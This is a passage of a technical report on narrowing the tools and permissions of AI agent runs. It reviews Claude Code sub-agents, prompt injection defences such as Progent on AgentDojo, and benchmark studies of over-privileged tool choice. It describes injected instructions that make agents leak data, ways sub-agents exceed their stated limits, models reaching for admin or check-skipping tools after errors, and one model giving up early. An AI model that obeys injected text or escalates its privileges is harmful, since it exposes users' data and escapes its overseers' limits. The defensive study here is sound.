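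A further filter limits background sub-agents, other than forks, to about 20 of Claude Code's built-in tools, even if their own lists name others. It doesn't remove any MCP tools. The permitted built-in tools include the command line, the file-writing tools and web access, so the filter confines a run very little. Because it applies only in the background, the same sub-agent file can give a run different tools there than in the foreground.

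### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A harness can keep a run from using a tool by leaving it out of the list the model receives, or by listing it and refusing the call. Claude Code does both at its nesting limit. It hides the tool for starting sub-agents from ordinary sub-agents, but shows it to forks and refuses the call. A fork has the same tool definitions as its parent run, which lets its first request reuse text the provider has already cached. Removing a tool would presumably prevent this reuse.

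Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, argue for hiding tools that a task doesn't require from the model. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete. If it can see them while it reads a stranger's message, safety depends entirely on the model declining to use them. Hiding them also saves turns that would be wasted on refused calls.

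Hiding a tool from the model limits a run only if the harness also rejects calls to tools that are not on the list, because the model might name a tool that appeared in its training data or earlier in the conversation. Iyer and Babu make this an explicit assumption of their method.

Unlike hiding a tool, refusing a call can depend on the call's details. For example, the harness can let a run email a colleague but block emails to any other address. It can also explain the refusal so that the model tries something else, whereas a model that never saw a tool may be unable to report what it was missing. The two methods work well together, with the harness hiding tools the task never needs and checking calls to the rest.

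### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They distinguish five levels at which a builder can apply least privilege. Suppose a background run has to find the monthly invoices from a printing firm in a mailbox and enter the totals in a spreadsheet:

| Level | What the harness decides | In the invoice task |
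| :- | :- | :- |
| Tool list | Which tools the run has | It can search mail, read mail and add a spreadsheet row, but not send mail, delete mail or make payments |
| Single call | Whether this step needs the tool | It can add a row only after opening an invoice, and only one row per invoice |
| Arguments | What values a call may contain | It can search only for mail from the printing firm, and add rows only to the expenses sheet |
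| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | It receives the invoice number, date and total, without the bank details or the rest of the message |
| Delegation | What the run can pass to a sub-agent | A sub-agent that reads a scanned invoice gets that one file, without the mailbox or the spreadsheet |

If the tool list were the only limit, the run could read every message in the mailbox, including those about payroll. The limit on arguments prevents that. The limit on returned data also protects against prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in the body of an invoice never reaches the model if the harness passes on only three fields. This works for invoices in a predictable format but is much harder when a run has to summarise free text.

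Many systems limit only which tools an agent can call. Surapani and colleagues object that this reduces the number of tools but leaves each one as powerful as before. They find that the agent permission systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft restrict categories of tools or the roles an agent can take, but don't record which user's task justifies a call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers restrict tools but don't check individual calls by default. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 of the 35 participating developers had controlled both the data and the tools their agents could reach.

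Permission to use a tool can be broader than the specific use a person intends. Many websites let a program act on a user's behalf through a standard called OAuth, in which the user grants permissions called scopes. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, and that permission doesn't restrict the amount or the recipient.

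A $500 ceiling would help, but the agent could still pay $499. No one can write a fixed scope in advance for "a quarter of my Citi balance", because the right amount depends on the balance, which another bank has to supply. Sharma and colleagues conclude that finer scopes will not solve the problem, and that the task has to determine what each call may contain.

When an agent delegates work, a sub-agent can end up with more authority than its part of the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness in which the program sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the model reads any text from the codebase. The agent has to request a specific grant for each sub-agent it starts. Text the agent reads after the ceiling is set could lead it to request too much, but the sub-agent's authority cannot exceed the ceiling.

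### What a tool can cause

Several sub-agents in Claude Code's manual have more authority than their descriptions suggest. Anthropic describes one, a code reviewer, as read-only. Its tool list omits the tools for writing and editing files but includes Bash, a shell that runs whatever command it receives. The reviewer uses Bash to list recent code changes, but Bash can also overwrite or delete files, so the tool list alone doesn't make the reviewer read-only. It stays read-only if the model follows its prompt, or if permission rules or a sandbox block such commands.

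Elsewhere in the manual, a reviewer has only the tools for reading files, finding them by name and searching their text, and these do match its description. It can't list recent changes itself, but a program could list them with one command beforehand and include the output in the task message. Replacing a general tool with the output of one command is often the easiest way to restrict what a run can do.

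The script that checks the database sub-agent's shell commands has a similar weakness. It uses a denylist, so its author has to think of every word that could change data. The manual prints two versions of the script. One blocks seven words, and the other also blocks REPLACE and MERGE. Anyone who copied the shorter version has a weaker limit, with nothing to indicate that it is weaker.

The script may also fail to run. On macOS and Linux, if its author forgets to mark the file as executable, the check fails without blocking anything. Claude Code skips the script if the user hasn't marked the project folder as trusted, and ignores it if the sub-agent comes from a plugin. In each of these cases, the sub-agent still starts with access to the shell.

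A read-only database account is a stronger limit than the script. The database checks what each statement would do against the account's rights, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. This check runs in the database, so it still works if the script is missing. It would also permit the harmless search for the word "update" that the script blocks. However, the sub-agent must not be able to use any other account, and a shell on a developer's machine may be able to read files that contain other passwords.

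When an author turns on persistent memory for a sub-agent, Claude Code automatically enables the Read, Write and Edit tools so that the sub-agent can manage its notes. A reviewer with three search tools thus gains two tools for changing files, through a setting that seems to affect only memory. The manual does not mention confining these tools to the memory directory.

Restricting a tool that sends messages can matter as much as restricting one that writes files. In Claude Code, a sub-agent with the messaging tool can resume a finished sub-agent, which keeps the tools it had before. A read-only sub-agent could therefore message one that can edit files and have it make a change, much as a user of Hardy's compiler could have it write to a file that the user wasn't allowed to change.

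A tool's authority depends on what it can cause, whatever its name. The coding harness in *Authority Is Not a String* sorts tools by effect. Its "write" and "edit" tools both count as writing, while its shell belongs to a separate class for running programs. A builder can do something similar by hand by working out the worst each tool could do if called with any arguments, including the effects of other programs or sub-agents the call might start.

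### Dangerous combinations

Tools that are acceptable one at a time can be dangerous together. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, named the best-known case in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is at risk if it can access private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the text that makes the agent collect the data and send it to them.

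An outsider can trick an agent into leaking private data only if the agent can access that data, read text from outsiders and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the attack. An agent that reads private mail but can't send anything may produce a distorted summary, but it can't leak the mail. One that browses the web and sends messages but has no private data has nothing to leak. If an agent has private data and can send messages but reads only text its user wrote, outsiders can't instruct it.

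*Agents Rule of Two* (Meta, 2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Nobody supervises a background run, so a builder without such a check has to give up one of the three. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, and an injected instruction that deletes files does harm even if no data leaves the machine.

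A harness could apply such a rule by labelling each tool with the properties it brings, combining the labels of all the tools in a run, and refusing to start a background run that has all three properties. For 20 tools, this takes 20 sets of labels, whereas reviewing every group of three tools would take 1,140 reviews. Some tools bring more than one property. A tool that fetches web pages brings in outside text and sends requests to other people's servers, and a shell with network access and the user's files may bring all three. A background sub-agent in Claude Code that inherits its parent run's tools will often have all three properties, with only the permission rules limiting what it can do.

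Splitting the tools among several sub-agents doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a known attack on Android phones in which one app could read email passwords and another had internet access. Neither could steal the passwords alone, but the first could pass them to the second. A sub-agent that reads private files and one that posts to the web can leak data in the same way if a parent run carries text between them. The labels therefore have to cover all the runs that exchange information as a group, rather than each run separately.

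Combinations of tools can also cause harm without an attacker. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can see a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, and may infer a relationship that no single source discloses. They see no settled solution, partly because people want assistants to connect scattered facts.

A harness can also make permission to use a tool depend on what the run has already done, which is less drastic than removing the tool. For example, a run that can read private files and send email could lose the ability to send email once it opens a private file. Some of the developers in *The Perils of Agency* restricted combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of services that shouldn't have it. The drawback is that the harness has to track what each run has read, including what it learned from its sub-agents' reports.

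### Narrowing tools for each task or step

A fixed list has to include every tool a run might need at any point. Several systems try to improve on this by setting narrower limits for each task or step. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the limits and an ordinary program to enforce them.

A policy in Progent is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a recipient equal to "alice". Progent checks each call against the rules for that tool, trying those that forbid before those that allow. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and returns an error with the reason and a request that the agent continue the user's task another way.

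Shi and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes the first policy. It allows only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a second policy that also allows reading recent email, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages. Since this adds permissions, it takes effect only after approval.
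3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes to allow Slack messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so the program applies it immediately.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls the tool for sending email. No rule allows that tool, so the program blocks the call.
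5. The agent posts the summary to Slack and finishes.

The injected email might also deceive the model that writes the policy into proposing to allow sending email. The program therefore compares every proposal with the current policy. It applies a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. A proposal that drops nine permissions and adds one counts as an expansion and needs approval.

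Arguments can take endlessly many values, so the program can't compare the two sets call by call. Instead, it uses an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If none exists, the change is a narrowing. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow between approvals, even if the text the agent reads has badly misled either model.

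As a further precaution, Progent has the model check whether the latest call could justify a policy change before proposing one. This check doesn't use the call's result. For instance, a run that has just written a file rarely needs a new policy.

### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested the system mainly on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email, calendars and files. In an attack, the data that the agent's tools return contains planted instructions to do something harmful. The attack success rate is how often the agent carries out the attacker's task. Task success is how often it completes the user's task, with or without an attack.

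With GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of policies, the results depended on who approved expansions:

| Treatment of the policy | Attack success rate |
| :- | -: |
| No policy | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed for the whole run | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates on, every expansion denied | slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

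Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. Allowing updates reduced attacks further even when the system approved every expansion, probably because many updates tighten the rules as the agent learns names and addresses. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person approving them would see few requests.

Shi and colleagues report that the agent maintained its task success both with and without attacks. With other models as the agent, task success stayed level or fell marginally without attacks, and rose under attack because fewer runs were diverted. The policies reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

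Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence, in which a model selects the tools a task needs before the agent starts and the harness removes the others. The simpler defence reduced task success more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks. They attribute this to its ignoring the arguments of tool calls. A task that includes sending one email needs the email tool, and a list can only give the agent the whole tool or withhold it.

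GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 39.9% is a poor guide to how often the same attacks would work on current models. The tests also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools, so they mainly measured limits on actions. Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that steers an agent towards one seller's product, or attacks that only distort what the agent writes. Distorted output matters for sub-agents because their parent runs act on their reports.

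On a different benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task. Manually written rules brought the rate to zero. A model that writes a policy has mostly tool names and descriptions to work from, and these are what made the read-only reviewer misleading.

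### Other ways to narrow each step

Iyer and Babu's risk-aware causal gating hides tools instead of judging calls. Each tool's description lists the facts it requires, the facts it establishes, its risk level and the authorisation it needs. The harness works out the shortest route from the facts established so far to the run's goal, and shows only the tools for the next step. Tools that carry risk also stay hidden until they are authorised. For example, the tool for sending email appears only when "recipient confirmed" is true.

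The route also depends on risk. Each step adds 1 to a route's weight, and an irreversible action such as a payment or deletion adds a further 4λ, where the operator chooses λ. A safe route that is k steps longer than one with a single irreversible action has a lower total weight if k < 4λ. At λ = 2, the harness would take up to seven extra steps to avoid one irreversible action.

On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, their method stopped every injected call to a high-risk tool that an attack targeted, and agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. The method depends on accepting authorisation only from trusted sources, such as a confirmation from the user. When Iyer and Babu let text from an email establish authorisation, the defence failed. The method also doesn't prevent calls with bad arguments once a tool is visible to the agent.

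Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which first reconstructs and verifies what each tool does, then filters the tools at every step. That order makes sense because tool names and descriptions often mislead. AgenTRIM's developers also evaluated it on AgentDojo.

Sharma and colleagues move the check to the services that receive the calls. In their system, PAuth, each service gets the user's original request and works out which call it should receive. If the user asks to pay a quarter of their balance at Citi from their account at Chase, Chase works out that the payment to Citi should be a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 to Citi goes through, while a payment of $101 triggers a question to the user.

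PAuth's developers tested it on AuthBench, which they built by extending AgentDojo. PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls, including ones with changed amounts and substituted tools. It would need much more cooperation than the other systems, though. Every service has to run a language model, translate requests correctly and sign its data, so a builder who controls only the harness can't introduce PAuth alone.

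### Policies that are too broad or too narrow

The objection that nobody can specify a task's needs in advance is especially strong for systems that start from a short request. Ji and colleagues define excess privilege as any action outside the minimal set that would fulfil the user's request, but they concede that this set is often unknown in advance. In the case of Alice's to-do list, a policy based on the request alone would have permitted only one search, and the task would have failed at that point if nobody could approve more.

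Sometimes there is no single minimal set of permissions, even in principle. MiniScope, another system for limiting tools, treats one permission as smaller than another if the larger contains it, as permission to manage a mailbox contains permission to read it. But a run might be able to learn the date of a meeting either by reading a whole mailbox or by editing a single calendar, and neither permission contains the other. MiniScope assigns each permission a weight and calculates the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is only one such set. If there are several, someone must choose between them by judging which harm is worse.

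Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. A request to transfer exactly $100 to Bob is clear, but the usual permission for it is much too broad. For unclear requests, they suggest having the agent restate the task and ask the user to confirm it. Narrowing permissions is worthwhile when a request is precise, but it doesn't help with requests like Alice's list, which are clear and still leave out most of what the agent has to do. Sharma and colleagues also assumed unambiguous tasks in their tests, so the perfect score is not evidence about vague ones.

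A policy that is slightly too narrow can seriously hinder a long task. If it wrongly refuses 2% of necessary calls, and these mistakes are independent, a task that needs 5 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, and a task that needs 20 has about a 33% chance. A refusal doesn't always make the task fail, because the agent may find another way to complete it. Surapani and colleagues recommend that researchers report false refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the number of attacks blocked.

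Policies that allow too much are harder to notice, since the task still succeeds. The model may not compensate by limiting itself, because models often choose a more powerful tool than they need, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's hand-written policies are prone to error and that injected text may lead an update to relax the rules. Comparing the old and new policies addresses the second problem only if someone rejects bad expansions. In a background run, the safe setting is to deny all expansions, so tasks that turn out to need more permissions will sometimes end unfinished.

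If a run does the same job every time, its builder can write the policy by hand instead of deriving it from a prompt. The builder can then replay the calls from past runs against the policy to see which it would have refused. If the job needs a refused call, the policy is too narrow. Otherwise, the run should never have made that call. Rules that no past call has used are candidates for removal. The builder does this work once, at the start, while a general-purpose sub-agent needs a new policy for every task.

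## How models behave with narrow and broad tool sets

If a model with broad tools used only the ones its task needed, nobody would have to write a policy for each task. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a coding agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. If its user signs in with a classic access token that covers repositories in general, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work on every repository the user can access. The risk from the extra tools depends partly on whether the model uses them, and the case for removing them depends on how removal affects the work.

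### A test of which tools models pick

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested the first point with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 invented scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, each of which can complete the task alone. Three tools are narrow and three are over-privileged, meaning they use administrator rights, affect more people or systems than necessary, skip safety checks, expose extra data, or make a lasting change where a temporary one would do.

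In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's reporting manager. The narrow tools make the change through the normal personnel system, which validates and logs it. One of the broad tools writes directly to the employee database, and another updates every company directory at once with master credentials.

The tools are simulated and return prepared messages. The first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance. A second call to the same tool succeeds. The broad tools always work the first time. The agent has up to five turns, enough to try all three narrow tools and retry one.

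A tool call is over-privileged if there is a tool with a lower privilege level that could also complete the task and that the agent has not yet tried. The over-privileged use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent makes at least one such call within five turns.

Six of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested had a rate above 30%. Two small models did especially badly, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. But Qwen3.5-397B, which is about fifty times larger, still reached 33.3%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

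The models used some kinds of excess authority much more often than others. Qwen3.5-397B used an over-privileged tool in 45.7% of the scenarios where the broad tools skipped safety checks, and in 42.4% of those where they used administrator rights. It did so in only 13.1% of those where the broad tools affected more users or systems than the task required. Yang and colleagues suggest that models favour tools that remove obstacles to finishing the task.

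### Escalation after a failed call

GPT-5.2 used a broad tool in 53 scenarios, a rate of 9.7%. It started with a broad tool in only 5 of them. In 13 it had first tried one narrow tool, and in 35 it had tried two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tested three small models on a version in which every tool worked the first time. In that version, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged use rate of 56.6% in the version with tool errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Most of these two models' over-privileged calls were therefore reactions to tool errors.

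The official rate also leaves out many avoidable calls. If an agent tries each narrow tool once, gets three errors and then calls a broad tool, the call does not count, although any of the narrow tools would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson and colleagues counted these calls too:

| Model | Over-privileged use rate | Used a broad tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
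| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 eventually used a broad tool in nearly nine out of ten scenarios, usually after working through the narrow tools, although the official rate makes it look fairly careful.

Claude's low rates have a different drawback, which is that it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. In most scenarios it tried each of the three narrow tools once, got an error each time, and then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This is a safe way for a background run to fail, because the parent run can read the report and try again later. But a second call to any of the three tools would have finished the task.

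### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried to correct this behaviour with a prompt. It tells the agent to use the least powerful tool that can do the task and, after an error, to retry that tool or try others at the same level before moving to a more powerful one. The prompt reduced over-privileged use, but its effect weakened as failures accumulated.

Parkinson and colleagues found larger effects with nearly the same instruction. The rate of over-privileged tool use fell from 38.4% to 9.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, from 18.0% to 3.9% for Kimi K2.5 and from 5.7% to 1.5% for GPT-5.2. They also tested labels at the end of each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". To prefer the least powerful tool, a model has to identify it, and the descriptions don't always make clear which one it is.

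The labels alone reduced the official rate for every model that had much room to improve. However, they mainly changed the order in which the models tried the tools. For example, when Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, it behaved differently under three treatments:

1. With no instruction or labels, it tried one narrow tool, received an error and immediately used a broad one.
2. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, received three errors and then used the same broad tool.
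3. With labels and the instruction, it tried one narrow tool, received an error and called the same tool again, which worked.

The share of tasks that each model completed without any broad tool shows the difference better than the official rate:

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
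| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction helped every model in the table, and adding labels helped the three that escalated most. GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone than with both. Even at the best result, 68.9%, almost a third of the tasks were either unfinished or finished with more authority than necessary.

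To check whether the labels worked because of their content, the researchers replaced them with notes of the same length about each tool's response time. The notes did not reduce over-privileged use in any of the eight models, and they raised DeepSeek's rate by 12.1 percentage points. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, randomising 30% of the cost figures preserved most of the benefit. Labels can therefore be somewhat rough, but they have to come from someone trustworthy, because a model may also follow a wrong label.

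The other option is to train models to prefer narrow tools. Yang and colleagues first trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 worked examples in which the agent compared the tools' permissions and kept to the narrow ones. They then trained the models on further scenarios, with a reward of 1 for completing the task with narrow tools alone, 0.3 for trying every narrow tool without completing the task that way, and −1 for using a broad tool before trying every narrow one. The over-privileged use rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models, both with 4 billion parameters, ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. The one with the lower rate was a version trained to reason at length before it acts. All three kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

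Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not have the same effect. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two other small models. Both became far less likely to carry out harmful tasks, but the over-privileged use rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. This makes sense because updating an employee's manager is a harmless request, which the model has no reason to refuse.

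The trained Qwen3-8B's rate was only slightly better than the 29.8% that the untrained model had with an instruction in the later experiment. The comparison is loose because the two experiments had different starting rates, but it suggests trying the instruction first. The training may also have taught the model to retry, which suits this benchmark unusually well. In the practice scenarios, as in the test, a narrow tool always failed once and then worked, so a model could earn the full reward by retrying. Retrying would help less with a tool that was really broken.

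### How far the simulated test carries over

ToolPrivBench gives models only tools that are sufficient for the task, so they never need a broad one. Two models and then human reviewers checked this from the tools' names and descriptions. But the agent doesn't know about these checks, and after two narrow tools fail, it might reasonably suspect that the whole personnel system is down and that only a direct database change will work. A human administrator under pressure to finish might think the same. The test therefore shows that models escalate when they don't have to, but it can't show how well they judge whether to escalate in settings where a broad tool is sometimes necessary.

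Every narrow tool fails on its first call and no broad tool ever fails, so switching to a broad tool always works. Real services fail less regularly, and the rates of 6% to 8% measured without errors are probably a better guide to how the two Qwen models behave in ordinary use.

The rates also depend on details of the setup. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% in the original test to 12.9% in the later one, where it often responded to an error by calling tools that did not exist. The five large models in both experiments ranked in the same order each time, which gives some reason to trust the differences between them more than the exact figures.

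Even with these limits, the results are a reason not to put a powerful tool on a run's allowlist as a fallback, because many models would use it during a brief outage. A harness could make this less likely by retrying calls that fail with a temporary error before it reports the error to the model. Retrying is safe only when a repeated call has no extra effect, since retrying a payment that had already gone through might pay twice.

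### Removing tools from coding agents

The other question is whether a run does worse work when the harness takes tools away. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared three tool sets in Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in Codex, running GPT-5.5:

- The full set contained each agent's usual tools, including those for reading, searching and editing files and a shell.
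- The shell set removed the editing tools but kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching.
- The code set replaced everything with one tool that runs Python and shell commands and remembers its variables between calls.

The agents attempted 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench and 93 computation tasks, such as processing a dataset into a required output file. Each agent attempted each task three times with every tool set. The researchers compared the code set with whichever of the other two cost less, which was the shell set for computation and the full set for bug fixes:

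| Task and agent | Change in cost | Change in success (percentage points) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Computation, Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computation, Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 |
| Bug fixes, Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 |
| Bug fixes, Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Giving the agents a single tool changed how they worked and how much they spent, but had little effect on which tasks they could do.

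Codex saved money on bug fixes by combining several operations in one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, and its scripts printed less unnecessary text for the model to read. Claude Code didn't combine operations this way. It also had to write a script for every edit instead of making a short call to the full set's editing tool, so it produced about 40% more output. Much of its extra cost came from runs that failed. On the bugs it usually fixed with each of the three tool sets, the difference in cost shrank to 4.1%.

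Removing tools didn't always save money. Codex's bug fixes cost the most with the shell set, 4.8% more than with the full set.

The Codex results also depend on the model following an instruction. Claude Code has a setting that disables tools, but Codex had no such setting for its file-editing tool, so the researchers told the model in the prompt not to use it. The model mostly complied: in 110 recorded runs, they found 7 uses of the tool with the shell set and 4 with the code set, compared with 344 with the full set. The count covers only calls that Codex recorded as file changes, so they treat the Codex results as conditional on the model having followed the prompt.

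A more serious problem with using this experiment to defend confinement is that the code set, despite having the fewest tools, still included a shell. The agent therefore kept all its authority, as the "read-only" code reviewer with Bash did. The researchers also turned off the agents' permission prompts and sandboxes. The experiment shows that a coding agent can do without specialised tools when it keeps a general one, but it did not test an agent that kept the specialised tools and lost the shell, which is the usual way to confine a sub-agent that searches a codebase.

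### The number of tools on the list

A long list of tools uses many tokens before the model calls any of them. The harness sends each tool's name, description and arguments with every request. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) points out that this multiplies the tokens used by the list by the number of turns. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Over 15 turns, the model would read 825,000 tokens of definitions, compared with about 71,000 for five tools of average length. With a 90% discount for cached text after the first turn, the long list would still cost as much as 132,000 full-price tokens.

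The effect on success is smaller, at least until the tool list no longer fits in the model's context. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent running a Qwen model with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. In the ordinary setup, the model received every tool definition. In code mode, it wrote programs that called the tools and did not need all the definitions in its context.

| Tools available | Success, all definitions | Tokens per task | Success, code mode | Tokens per task |
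| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 42 | 90% | 87,460 | 100% | 4,677 |
| 200 | 90% | 163,969 | 90% | 10,390 |
| 2,000 | 0% | did not fit | 90% | 14,255 |

There were only ten tasks, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a single task and could be due to chance. The differences in tokens are much too large to be due to chance.

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger experiment. The experiment drew on 524 tasks in areas such as finance and travel, and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to agents running GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It tested seven gateways, which are programs that connect an agent to many tool servers. When a gateway showed the agent the full list of tools, success declined slightly as the list grew, and token use rose in proportion to its length. Gateways that let the agent search for tools kept both nearly constant. With few extra tools,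 though, the full list was faster because the agent didn't have to use turns to search.

Even a fairly strong model can pick the wrong tool when its list includes a few plausible alternatives. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compared a fixed list of five candidates with a list whose length varied with the request and tended to be shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time with the variable lists and 87.1% with the fixed ones. When the right tool was on the list but the search had not ranked it first, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%.

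A builder can save these tokens without reducing the agent's authority. In code mode or behind a searchable gateway, the agent can still call tools whose definitions it hasn't seen. An allowlist reduces both the definitions the agent reads and the tools it can call.

### Where narrow tools help and where they block the work

Narrow tools help most when part of the task is already built into them. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) compared ways for small models to answer questions from a database. In one, the model wrote its own queries in SQL, the standard database language. In another, it chose from tools made for that subject, each with a prewritten query. The models used 3,582 tokens and 5.2 seconds per correct answer with the prewritten queries, compared with 11,858 tokens and 51.9 seconds when they wrote their own. Dividing the average tokens per question by the tokens per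 correct answer implies that the models were right about 85% of the time with the prewritten queries and 33% with their own.

A database sub-agent with narrow tools would be safer and better at its job than one with a shell and a script that looks for forbidden words, but it could answer only the questions its designer had anticipated. Larger models write better SQL, so they would probably gain less from narrow tools.

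Removing tools that the task doesn't need seems to make little difference to success. In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) gave agents 25 software repair tasks. Besides the code, the agents could read the program's logs, the developers' chat messages and their list of planned work. With all three extra sources, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9. With the logs as the only extra source, each solved 9. Another model judged only 7 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 49 chat searches useful, so removing the chat also reduced the agent's wasted calls.

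Removing the logs as well reduced the totals to 6 and 5. The sample is small, but both models did worse, and logs are where one would expect to find the exact error. All three sources were read-only, so a builder concerned only with write access would have had no reason to remove any of them, but one who wanted the shortest possible tool list might have removed the logs, even though they mattered to the results.

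It is hard to tell in advance which tools a task will need. *Beyond Plain MCP* also tested a component that chose a short list of tools for each task. The component included only 65% of the needed tools when it chose from 200, and 44% when it chose from 2,000. With 2,000 tools, the agent succeeded on 40% of the tasks and used about 370,000 tokens on each, as it repeatedly tried to get what was missing. When the harness instead switched to code mode with every tool available and limited further requests to two, success rose to 90% and token use fell to about 34,000. Because this fallback restores the full set of tools, it no longer confines the agent to the short list.

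Even a tool list known to be sufficient can be too short. *InData* (2025) tested models on data analysis with 100 tools, and then with only the tools used in a verified solution to each question. The larger models did better with all 100. The paper suggests that they can handle long lists. Another possible reason is that the verified solution was one of several, and a model that would have used a different one no longer had the tools for it. A builder who derives an allowlist from past runs should therefore use several successful runs, not just the shortest.

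Narrow runs thus do worse work when they lack a tool they need, but mostly not when they lack only irrelevant ones. The hardest case is a broad tool that is unnecessary but convenient. On ToolPrivBench, Kimi K2.5 completed 92.8% of the tasks, nearly all of them with a broad tool. If the harness had offered only the three narrow tools, Kimi could not have escalated. It might have retried one of them and finished, or given up as Claude usually did. Neither team that used the benchmark tested this condition, although it would directly measure how much an allowlist hurts performance when a run's tools are sufficient but unreliable.

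## Limits on what a run can write

Many background runs need a shell to run tests or list recent commits, but an allowlist that includes a shell restricts very little. A write scope can still confine these runs because it limits what they can change, whichever tool they use.

### What counts as a write

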